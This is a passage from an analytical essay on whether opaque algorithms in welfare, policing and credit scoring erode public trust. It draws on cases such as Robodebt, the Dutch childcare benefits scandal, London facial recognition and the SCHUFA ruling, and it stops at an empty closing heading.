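### Trust in Centrelink and in the government

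Australia has several surveys on trust, but they started at different times and ask different questions.

| Survey | What people rated | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Election Study | Whether people in government can be trusted | 43% in 2007, 26% in 2016, 25% in 2019, 30% in 2022 |
| OECD | High or moderately high trust in government | 38% in 2021, 46% in 2023, 51% in 2025 |
| Australian Public Service Commission | Trust in national public services in general | 61% in the 2022 report, 58% in 2024, 62% in 2025 |
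| Australian Public Service Commission | Trust in Centrelink | 63% in both the 2022 report and 2022–23 |

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the civil service, runs the only one of these surveys that asks about Centrelink. According to the commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025*, the survey's baseline is March 2019, about four years after the Robodebt pilot, so it has no figures from before the scheme. If the notices had already lowered trust in Centrelink by then, the baseline would include that loss. Respondents are volunteers from an online panel who answer only in English, and the commission changed the answer scale in 2023–24.

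Centrelink does rate poorly. The 2022 report ranked it last, at 63%. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust and satisfaction with Australian public services* gives the same figure for 2022–23, including people who only "somewhat" trusted it, compared with 87% for the electoral commission. In the same agency's *Trust in Australian public services* (2024), the disability insurance scheme and Centrelink were the least trusted services.

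Robodebt may not fully explain why Centrelink rates lower than the electoral commission, because the agencies also differ in other ways. Centrelink deals with people who are short of money, and it can refuse them support. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025), 59% of people earning less than A$1,250 a week trusted public services, compared with 69% of those who earned more. The disability scheme, which also decides who qualifies for support, had similarly low ratings despite having no equivalent of Robodebt.

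Centrelink's unchanged score is better evidence. The royal commission held hearings from late 2022 to March 2023, and the media widely reported ministers' and officials' explanations of their actions. If hearing about the scandal had turned the general public against Centrelink, its rating for 2022–23 should have dropped. It stayed at 63%, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. By 2025, Centrelink was one of five agencies for which trust or satisfaction had risen by more than five points.

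People whose trust in public services had changed mostly attributed the change to their own dealings with an office. Those whose trust had risen mentioned shorter waits, better websites, clearer communication and helpful staff. One woman whose trust had fallen had gone three months without income while an office processed her claim, a delay that can do a lot of harm even when no algorithm is involved. Opacity may still affect trust in agencies, because clarity about how a service makes decisions was among the things people were least satisfied with. The survey can't show whether those people would have trusted the service more if it had explained its decisions.

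The Australian Election Study, which academics carry out after each federal election, is the only series on trust in government in the table that starts before Robodebt. Trust fell by 17 points between 2007 and 2016, before the scheme became a national controversy. It fell by one point, well within the margin of error, between the 2016 and 2019 elections, when Centrelink sent out hundreds of thousands of notices and critics condemned them in parliament and the press. The government that ran the scheme won the 2019 election.

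The OECD's trust figures for Australia begin in 2021, after the debts had been ruled unlawful, and rise by 13 points in four years. *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*, a ministerial press release by Gorman, compares Australia's 51% with an OECD average of 40%. Trust rose over a period that included the whole royal commission, which published severe findings about an Australian government department. Australians voted out the responsible government in 2022, and its successor set up the inquiry, so people could blame the previous ministers and think better of the new ones. The inquiry may also have raised trust by showing that the state could examine its own conduct. The survey can't separate these explanations, or rule out that trust would have risen even more without the scandal.

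The scandal did not leave Australians unusually suspicious of government technology either. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports that they were more confident than the OECD average on all six outcomes of government AI in the 2025 survey. But FBC News' *Public trust in politicians drops amid voter cynicism* (2026) reports a survey in which almost six in ten Australians said that their elected representatives do not serve their interests, a share that has grown steadily. Trust in government and faith in politicians can evidently move in different directions.

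### Too few victims to move a national survey

National surveys may miss even a complete loss of trust among victims, because victims are a small share of the population. Australia had about 20 million adults at the time, so if each of the 470,000 demands had gone to a different person, recipients would have been about 2.4% of adults. If 46% of recipients had trusted the government and all of them had stopped, national trust would have fallen by about 1.1 points, which is less than the margin of error of a typical survey of 2,000 people.

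A larger fall could come only from people who had no debt and learned about the scheme from the news, and their reaction would depend on how journalists covered it. Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* describes an analysis of 42 news articles. The 2016 coverage mostly presented recipients as frauds, and the 2023 coverage presented them as vulnerable victims. The Australian Academy of the Humanities says that, according to the royal commission, a minister's office used friendly media to promote a "counter narrative" about catching welfare cheats, which included singling out people who complained. A voter who believed that narrative in 2017 had no reason to trust the government less, and might have approved of its firmness.

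### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. Between about 2012 and 2018, it wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters. It demanded back tens of thousands of euros from many of them and sometimes added a fine as large as the alleged fraud. A parent who had made a minor mistake, such as leaving out a signature or not paying a small part of the childminder's bill, could lose the whole year's allowance. Families lost their homes, and some lost custody of their children.

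From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning algorithm that gave each application a risk score, using Dutch citizenship as one of the risk factors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why the model had selected a particular family. Like Ruth Haldane's clerk, they could not have told a parent the reason.

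The opacity went well beyond the model. Many parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Some asked for their files and received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The tax administration also pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used, and human investigators, not the model, came up with this approach. Explaining the risk score would not have helped those families, and it would have helped the others only if an official had been willing to treat a missing signature as a mistake.

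The Dutch data protection authority found the tax administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. A parliamentary inquiry had concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that officials, ministers, parliament and judges had all failed the parents. The cabinet resigned the following month.

The number of victims is now in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*. The government had expected a few thousand victims but paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each. *NRC*'s sources say at least 20,000 of them were not victims. At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would total €600 million.

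Most of the dispute is about the "stop letter". The government treated parents as victims if the tax administration had stopped their allowance without first sending one, because they had then had no chance to show that they were honest. Officials warned from the beginning that the records showed many of these parents had received the letter, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to *NRC*'s sources, those in charge did not use the records because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. The ministry neither confirms nor explicitly denies the figure. It says it chose to believe parents at a time when people widely assumed the records were incomplete, and that it would have to reassess every file to know how many payments were wrong.

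A parent who says that nobody warned her may have received a letter years earlier and forgotten it, failed to understand it, or never opened it. She still experienced the process as opaque, even though the letter exists. Any study that recruits victims from the list of compensated parents will therefore mix people the state never told, people it told badly, and a few who clearly remember being told.

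### Dutch voters and Dutch trust

Two months after the cabinet resigned over the scandal, the Netherlands held a general election. The four governing parties went from 76 seats in the 150-seat lower house to 78. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained one seat and remained the largest. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had done much to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to nine. Her fellow campaigner Pieter Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat in the governing coalition. His party lost four seats, but he won more than 340,000 personal votes, so some voters did reward a politician for fighting on the parents' behalf.

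An election is a crude measure of trust. People choose between parties on many issues, and in March 2021 the main one was Covid. Voters may also have thought that the resignation settled the matter. The result shows that a government brought down by a scandal can keep its voters, but not that those voters still trusted the tax administration.

Surveys reported in *De laag-vertrouwensamenleving* ("The low-trust society"), by the sociologist Godfried Engbersen and colleagues (2021), show that the share of people who trusted the national government fell from about 70% in April 2020 to about 30% in September 2021. Trust was unusually high in April 2020 because the pandemic had just begun, and people in many countries rallied behind their leaders. The scandal came to a head during the next 17 months, but the same period included a long lockdown, a curfew that led to riots, the abrupt reopening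 and closing of nightclubs in the summer of 2021, and a row over whether Rutte had lied about trying to move Omtzigt to another job.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has measured trust in the lower house of parliament since 2012. About four in ten people trusted it in 2018 and 2019, when the first reports about the parents appeared. That rose to about half in 2020, then fell to a quarter in 2022, the lowest in the series. So trust did not fall when the scandal first emerged, and it kept falling after the cabinet had resigned and the government had promised compensation. About three-quarters of people still trusted judges in 2022, although the highest administrative court had upheld the harsh repayment rules for years. If outrage about the scandal had driven the decline, judges should have lost trust too.

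The scandal may still have contributed. Dutch politicians and journalists constantly mentioned it as an example of a state that did not listen, and this may have influenced how people judged later disputes. Comparing people who followed the scandal closely with people who did not would help a little, but it could not settle the question because people who follow politics differ from others in too many other ways. There were 26,000 victims among about 14 million adults, so their own loss of trust could not have lowered the national figures by more than about 0.2 points.

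### Serbia, Jordan and Telangana

Reports on poorer or less democratic places describe similar failures, but they rely on interviews and documents and do not measure trust. Serbia, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, introduced the Social Card system in 2022. It combines official records on people who claim social assistance and alerts social workers to apparent changes in their income or property. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) describes a Roma woman who lost her benefit because the system treated a charity's donation for her daughter's funeral as income. The A11 Initiative, a Serbian legal organisation, asked for the source code, and the authorities refused.

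Jordan, an autocratic monarchy, ranks households that apply for cash transfers with an algorithm the World Bank helped fund. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports in *Automated Neglect* that the algorithm uses 57 indicators of poverty, including a family's electricity and water use. Poor families may use more electricity because their homes are badly insulated or their appliances are old. Many of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed could not understand why a neighbour had qualified and they had not, and the report describes tension between neighbours and resentment of the system.

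In the Indian state of Telangana, software called Samagra Vedika matches records from different government departments to find people who are too well off for subsidised food. *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Al Jazeera, 2024) reports that Bismillah Bee's family lost its food card because the software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner with a similar name. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without telling people first. After the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancellations on the ground, they reviewed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 people (7.5%) eligible after all. The state refused to release the source code, citing the rights of the company that supplied it.

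The state's ruling party won 88 of 119 seats in the 2018 election, up from 63, while these cancellations were going on. This is only weak evidence that opacity does governments no political harm, because few people knew about the software until journalists investigated it years later. A family that lost its card without notice may have blamed a local clerk, a shopkeeper or a mistake in its own paperwork. As with the red health codes in Zhengzhou, people can hardly hold a government responsible for a system they have not heard of.

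Interviews can establish that someone lost food or money, what officials told them and how they understood it, but not how common a loss of trust is, because human rights organisations look for people whom a system has harmed. Interviews also can't be used to compare regimes, because nobody has asked the same questions about trust before and after a failure in Serbia, Jordan and Telangana. Fear may also affect what people say, especially if they depend on the same office for next month's payment.

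### Was opacity the cause?

All these failures combined opacity with other faults that could lower trust by themselves, such as errors, lawbreaking, overly harsh penalties or denial of problems. A Norwegian scandal is a useful comparison because it involved no algorithm. From at least 2012 until 2019, the country's welfare agency broke European law by penalising people for spending time in other European countries while on benefits. It wrongly demanded money back from at least 2,400 people, and courts wrongly convicted about 80 people of fraud, some of whom went to prison.

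| Case | Error | Illegality | Harshness | Opacity | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging misstated irregular incomes | Breached social security law | Recipients had to disprove debts | Simple rule, workings withheld | Officials concealed legal doubts |
| Dutch scandal | Treated honest parents as frauds | Unlawful use of nationality | Loss of a whole year's allowance | Unexplained scores, blacked-out files | Years of dismissed complaints |
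| Norway | Misread European rules | Breached European law | Prison sentences | Little: people knew the stated reason | Slow response to warnings |
| Telangana | Matched the wrong people | Cancelled cards without notice | Loss of subsidised food | Secret software, no notice | Refusal to release the code |

The Norwegians who went to prison knew it was because they had travelled abroad, but that reason was wrong in law. By contrast, opaque decisions that give people the benefits they are owed rarely lead to an inquiry. Together, these cases suggest that opacity does harm mainly by letting other faults continue. If Centrelink had printed its calculation on the first notices in 2016, thousands of people could have pointed out the same mistake within weeks, and a lawyer could have checked the calculation against the law. It did not, so the scheme lasted three more years, and the number of people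 with a grievance grew each month.

This makes it misleading to divide the lost trust into a share due to opacity and a share due to error. Suppose a flawed scheme wrongly accuses 10,000 people a month, and that openness would have ended it after three months while secrecy kept it going for 36. None of the 360,000 false accusations would have happened without the error, and 330,000 of them would not have happened without the secrecy either. The letter experiments would miss this effect because a participant who reads one letter can't see how many others the office has sent.

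The performance view fits the Australian ratings fairly well, since people mostly attributed changes in their trust to how an office had served them. Procedural fairness theory fits the recipients' accounts better, because they complained about silence, shame and having no one to talk to. The two groups may be judging different things. Most Centrelink clients never received a false debt, so they could judge it only by its waiting times.

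Studying recipients directly would give better evidence. Dutch officials checked the highest-scoring applications, so parents just above the cut-off were probably very similar to those just below it, apart from being investigated. If researchers could find both groups in the old records, they could measure the effect of the investigation by comparing how much each group trusts the government today. This comparison would not isolate the effect of opacity, because the investigated families also faced the harsh rules. An agency could isolate that effect by introducing a letter with the full calculation in one region at a time and, a year later, asking people who received the old and new versions how much they trusted the office and the government.

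## Policing and credit scoring in practice

People can live with opaque systems in policing and credit scoring for years without noticing them. A police force can send extra patrols to a street because of a computer forecast without telling residents, and a bank that turns down a loan may not know how the credit agency calculated the applicant's score. A welfare office, by contrast, has to contact people when it stops their payments, even if its letter explains little.

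The evidence on trust is stronger for policing than for credit scoring. Public bodies regularly survey people about their trust in the police, and researchers have run experiments on police AI. The best sources on credit scoring are court rulings and regulators' investigations, which are good evidence of what applicants could find out but don't measure how many people lost trust.

### Forecasts about places and people

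Place-based prediction estimates where crime is likely to happen. The Dutch police began using their Crime Anticipation System in Amsterdam in 2014 and began extending it nationwide in 2017. It divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated each square's risk of crimes such as burglary over the next two weeks. The estimates drew on past crimes, the distance to the homes of known suspects, and statistics about residents, such as their incomes. Commanders used the high-risk squares to plan patrols.

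Predictive policing software can generate records that seem to confirm its own forecasts. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and patrols normally discover 20 in each. One month, by chance, they discover 24 in the first. The software rates that neighbourhood as riskier, the force sends more officers there, and they discover 30 offences while patrols in the second still find 20. The records now show a growing gap, although both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences. Burglary forecasts suffer less from this problem because victims report most burglaries.

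A resident of a high-risk square sees more police cars but doesn't know that the software rated her street or that her neighbours' incomes affected the rating. She also receives no letter that she could contest. She may perceive almost no opacity, because she doesn't realise that anyone made a decision. An evaluation of the Dutch pilots found no clear effect on burglary, but it examined crime and police work and didn't cover residents' trust. In Dutch experiments, explanations raised trust in a police tool, but the participants were playing fraud victims who had asked the police for help, so the results don't show how the ratings affect residents' trust.

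Person-based prediction estimates who is likely to commit a crime or suffer one. From about 2013, Chicago's police used a Strategic Subject List that scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The score depended on facts such as a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been shot, and their arrests for violence. The data the city released in 2017, after pressure from journalists, covered almost 400,000 people. Most of them had no way of knowing they had a score unless an officer told them.

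Police visited some high-scoring people at home to warn them. One of them, Robert McDaniel, had no record of violence when officers came to his door in 2013. He later told The Verge that the visits made neighbours suspect him of informing, and that he was shot and wounded twice as a result. The police had told him about the prediction, but he couldn't check or challenge it, so the disclosure didn't protect him and may have put him in danger.

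Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found in 2016 that people on an early version of the Chicago police's list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2020 that the list's scores were unreliable and counted arrests that had never led to a conviction. The police had stopped using the scores a few months earlier.

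Neither investigation measured trust, and an ordinary poll of Chicagoans would not have isolated the list's effect. In November 2015 the city released a video of an officer shooting a Black teenager, Laquan McDonald, 16 times. Any fall in trust in those years could easily have been a response to the video rather than to the list, which few people had heard of.

### Matching faces in a crowd

Live facial recognition is more visible to the public than a forecast. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how the Metropolitan Police use it in London. Cameras film people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts officers, who compare the images and decide whether to stop the person. The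 software immediately deletes the numbers for faces that don't trigger an alert.

The police choose how closely a face must resemble one on their watchlist to trigger an alert. The Metropolitan Police's usual threshold is 0.64, according to the force's press release *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also stops more innocent people, and a higher one does the reverse. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports that the British Transport Police set a deliberately high threshold for a trial at railway stations and that after six months no alert had led to a confirmed match. Passengers could not have told whether this was because of the high threshold or because the system did not work.

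The Metropolitan Police in London have rapidly increased their use of live facial recognition. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, counts three deployments in 2020, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025 in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). In late 2025 the police also began a pilot with cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months, and the police made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. In November, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial in which 100 officers scan faces on the street with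 handheld devices.

The Metropolitan Police put up signs near their facial recognition cameras and publish their policy on using them. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker, challenged the policy in court. They did not dispute that it was public and comprehensible, but argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. The court rejected the claim in April 2026. It decided only whether the policy met the standard for a law that interferes with people's rights, not whether facial recognition is a good idea.

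Much remains hidden despite the published rules. People can't find out whether they are on a watchlist before they walk past a camera. Garbett complains that signs often stand where people are already within range, so they can't avoid the scan. She also asked how many officers each deployment needs, and the force refused to give even an average. The mayor told her that nobody adds up the costs separately. Without those figures, Londoners can't judge whether the same officers would have made more arrests by other means.

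In February 2024 the system matched Thompson with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement. The ability to contest the match on the spot mattered more to him than any explanation of how the software works, because he needed the officers to act on their doubts.

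### How often the cameras are wrong

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and wrongly flagged ten people, a rate of 0.0003%. Police stopped six of the ten, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none of them. The rate is so low partly because it counts everyone who walked past the cameras, almost none of whom could have set off an alert. Dividing by the number of people stopped gives a better measure of how reliable alerts are. Garbett reports that in 2025 the cameras led to 1,130 arrests, and that officers stopped another 925 people and took no further action. The force counted 12 false alerts that year, or roughly one for every 170 stops.

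Most of the 925 were therefore people the system had identified correctly. Watchlists include people who have to obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers often stop them just to check compliance. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Garbett is right that such stops can cause embarrassment, and the force gives people no record to show an employer when they arrive late, but it would be a mistake to count these stops as errors by the system.

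Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by facial recognition were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even with only ten people, the imbalance is unlikely to be pure luck. If 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about one time in 80. The watchlist could explain the imbalance even if the software is equally good at comparing any two faces. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the list, so a list with many Black faces will generate more false alerts for Black passers-by. The police force says that tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Outsiders would need to know who was on the lists and who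 walked past to find out which explanation is right.

Essex Police paused their deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the data protection regulator, the ICO, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Trust in the Metropolitan Police as the cameras spread

In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that facial recognition was "helping to drive trust", citing figures that 74% of Londoners trusted the force and 85% supported the technology. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which surveys Londoners continuously, reports in its *Public Voice Performance Overview* that trust in the force has since fallen, from 74% in the 12 months to June 2025 to 70% in the 12 months to June 2026. Over the same period, support for using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals fell by seven points to 77%.

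Blaming the cameras for the fall in trust would follow the force's own reasoning and be just as weak. MOPAC suggests that the fall may be connected with a BBC documentary about the force, broadcast in October 2025. Trust dropped immediately afterwards and took about three months to start recovering. Over the same 12 months, the share of Londoners who thought the police used stop and search fairly also fell, by five points, though stop and search is much older and doesn't depend on software.

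People's opinion of the police probably shapes their opinion of the cameras more than the reverse. An earlier survey summary, MOPAC's *Overall, most Londoners support the MPS’ use of Live Facial Recognition*, found in late 2022 that people who distrusted the force were about 25 points less likely to support the technology. The force deployed the cameras only six times that year, too rarely to have caused much distrust. If the documentary lowered trust in the police, it could also have lowered support for facial recognition without teaching viewers anything new about the technology. The four-country comparison of attitudes to facial recognition has the same problem.

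Support also depends on how pollsters ask the question. The table compares MOPAC's figures with three others. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports a survey for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Jaffer reports an Opinium poll for a company that sells face verification. *Polling Headlines* (2026) is from the Police Foundation, a policing think tank.

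| Source | Date | What people judged | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPAC | Late 2022 | Live facial recognition to identify serious criminals (London) | 80% |
| Biometric Update | January 2025 | Police facial recognition, to some degree (England and Wales) | 64% |
| MOPAC | Year to June 2025 | Live facial recognition to identify violent criminals (London) | 84% |
| MOPAC | Year to June 2026 | The same | 77% |
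| Jaffer | 2026 | Some use of facial recognition by police (London) | 70% |
| The Police Foundation | June 2026 | Police use of AI in general (London) | 33% |

People are more likely to agree when a question mentions violent criminals than when it asks about "AI" in general, which leaves them to imagine the worst. In the Police Foundation's poll, support rose to 60% or more for almost every specific use. Predicting which individuals will offend was one of three uses without majority support, so a list like Chicago's would probably have been unpopular in London if anyone had proposed it openly. The level of trust also varies with the question. About half of the Londoners in that poll trusted the force, compared with 70% in MOPAC's survey.

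Londoners don't appear to put openness first. When the ICO asked what matters most in regulating police facial recognition, people named accuracy (53%), officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%). This fits the performance view. But in the Opinium poll, 72% wanted the public to have a say in how police use the technology, which is closer to the emphasis on being heard in procedural fairness theory. The Metropolitan Police have kept using the cameras where elected councils objected. Newham's council voted against their use there in January 2023, and Garbett counts 31 deployments in the borough since.

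The people most exposed to the technology may also be those who trust the police least. In the latest survey, Black Londoners were eight points less likely than the average Londoner to trust the force, and people of mixed ethnicity were 15 points less likely. Garbett says police use the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents. A city-wide average could fail to show a serious loss of trust in these areas, just as national polls failed to show it among the victims of Robodebt.

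Comparing boroughs would be more informative than comparing years. MOPAC publishes its results by borough, so researchers could check whether trust fell more in Croydon after the fixed cameras arrived than in similar boroughs without them. This would detect only a large effect. If the survey reached 600 people a year in each borough, a change of less than about five points in Croydon could be due to chance. The comparison also could not separate the effect of opacity from the effects of the arrests, the signs and the extra officers. To isolate opacity, the force would have to give one area much more information than another about the same kind of deployment, such as who is on the watchlist and what each arrest costs.

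### When Americans learn which agency runs the system

Experiments avoid confounding by other events in the same year. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Participants read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool predicted where crime would occur or reviewed cases to detect officer misconduct, and whether participants read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

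Which agency used the tool mattered most. On a five-point scale, people trusted the sheriff to use it responsibly 0.27 points more than they trusted the FBI. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to let it use their personal data. Support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that could be due to chance. It averaged 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly on the side of opposition.

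On average, participants' answers did not depend on whether the tool monitored the public or the police. Party allegiance affected the answers more. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats trusted the two about equally. Compared with other participants, Black participants were slightly less supportive of predictive policing relative to the misconduct tool, but their trust was not significantly lower.

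People also trusted an agency that admitted it was not ready as much as one that admitted no problem, even though an agency that lacks the expertise to run a tool is more likely to make mistakes. This should worry anyone who relies on disclosure, because if people overlook a weakness stated in plain English, a published model or error rate may do little to help them recognise an untrustworthy system. However, all participants had already read that critics thought such systems prone to errors, so an admission of poor resources may have added little.

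The experiment measured trust in the sheriff or the FBI, not in the government as a whole. It can't show that AI lowers that trust, because every participant read about an agency using an AI tool. Participants may have preferred the sheriff because of how Americans already felt about sheriffs and the FBI. Schiff and colleagues also did not vary opacity, so their results describe the conditions around it, not its effect on trust.

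In an experiment by Merola and others, merely mentioning that officers use automatic licence plate readers lowered trust in the police among people who had trusted them highly. This suggests that learning about a surveillance tool can, for a few minutes, reduce trust in the agency that uses it. The effect might not appear in a survey of people who already distrust the police, because they have less trust to lose.

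### How a lender scores an applicant

While the welfare office investigates her claim, Ruth Haldane misses a card payment and applies for a small loan to cover the rent. Her bank uses a different kind of system. It asks a credit agency for a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. The agency has compared the records of many past borrowers to find which facts go with missed repayments, and a simple scorecard turns each fact into points.

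| Fact about Ruth | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 600 |
| Ten years at the same address | +15 |
| Late card payment in the past year | −35 |
| Using most of her card limit | −25 |
| Two recent loan applications | −15 |
| Total | 540 |

Suppose that at a credit score of 600, 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and that each 20-point drop halves those odds. At 540, the odds have halved three times to 3.75 to one, or about a 21% chance of default. The bank lends only to people who score at least 580, whose chance of default is at most about 6%, so it refuses an applicant who scores 540.

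The applicant's late payment took the most points off her score, but without it she would still have scored only 575, too low for the loan. Removing any one of the three deductions would not have been enough, but removing any two would have. Even a scorecard this simple can give someone the wrong idea of what to fix. Many lenders now use machine-learning models, where the effect of a late payment can depend on dozens of other facts, so the explanation an applicant gets is often an approximation.

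Divided responsibility adds another obstacle. The bank knows Ruth's score and its own cut-off but may not know the agency's formula, so it can refer her to the agency. The agency knows the formula but can truthfully say that it only supplied a number and refer her back to the bank, which made the decision.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that an agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no one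 to hold to account.

The SCHUFA judgment brings the agency under the EU data protection rules that restrict solely automated decisions with serious consequences. Where an exception allows such a decision, people can generally ask for human review and contest the result. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but the judgment did not settle how detailed that information must be.

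The same court addressed that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A firm that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

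The judges' example resembles the counterfactual letters in Henning and Langenbach's German experiment. Ruth would learn that she needed a score of 580 and would have reached 575 without the late payment. For the individual, the court preferred explainability to accessibility, but it left regulators and courts with access to the secret material.

The rulings establish what people may demand, but not how often they do so or whether an answer restores their trust. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people can calculate themselves. Comparing people's trust before and after such a change would be a better test than most hypothetical scenarios, though other changes at the agency might also affect trust.

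### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Credit applicants in the United States have had a right to know why they were refused since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either state the main reasons or explain how to obtain them. Telling applicants that their score was too low does not count as a reason. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, advised lenders that the duty applies even when their model is too complex to explain easily.

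The duty to state reasons comes from an act of Congress, so it remains in force when the bureau changes its policy or guidance. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to narrow other protections under the same regulation, including the rule against practices that harm protected groups even without intent to discriminate, but it left this duty in place.

A notice can meet the requirement and still be of little use. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there too long or too briefly. Ruth's notice might accurately list late payment, card balance and recent applications without mentioning that correcting one would not be enough. Under the European ruling, people are entitled to a better explanation than the short list of reasons American law gives everyone who is refused, but they have to know to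 ask for it.

### The Apple Card

In 2019, Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder, Steve Wozniak, reported a similar gap. Customer service staff could not explain the difference, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. The case is a useful test because an investigator later checked that suspicion.

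The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Many couples had assumed that shared finances would bring them equal credit limits, but the bank assessed each spouse separately on factors such as income, debts and missed payments. A spouse who had only been an additional user on the other's card could have a much thinner credit record. When the department asked about particular complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions.

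The system was thus much less opaque to the bank than to its customers. Because it seemed opaque, people suspected a fault that the investigators did not find. The department criticised the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency that had undermined trust in fair credit decisions. The duty to give reasons for a refusal was little help because it did not apply to customers who accepted a card with a small limit.

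This case is the best evidence in the credit field that opacity by itself can damage decision trust. In the welfare scandals, secrecy hid real errors, so nobody could separate the effect of the secrecy on trust from the effect of the errors. But the department did not count how many customers had lost trust, and complaints that spread on social media come from the angriest people. A finding of no unlawful discrimination also does not mean that the outcome was fair in every sense. A wife may have a poor credit record because her husband holds the family's accounts, and a lender can lawfully count that against her.

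### Loans by phone in Kenya

In 2012, a Kenyan bank and the phone company Safaricom launched M-Shwari, which offers small loans to people with little or no banking history based on how they use their phones and mobile money. Lending apps such as Tala and Branch followed, and asked for permission to read data on customers' handsets. Applicants could get money within minutes without knowing which messages or payments had affected the decision.

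Much of the anger came later, when borrowers fell behind and some lenders contacted their relatives, friends and employers to shame them. In 2021 Kenya's parliament passed a law requiring digital lenders to get a licence from the central bank. In 2023 the country's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, nearly three million shillings for using people's contact details to send threatening messages.

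Apple Card customers saw an unexplained result and suspected misconduct. Many Kenyan borrowers got the result they wanted and learned only afterwards how the lender would use their data, so their case is closer to the concealment theory. Before they pressed "accept", they needed to know that the app could use their contact list to collect debts, and an explanation of the score would not have told them that.

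### Does a lender's secrecy affect trust in government?

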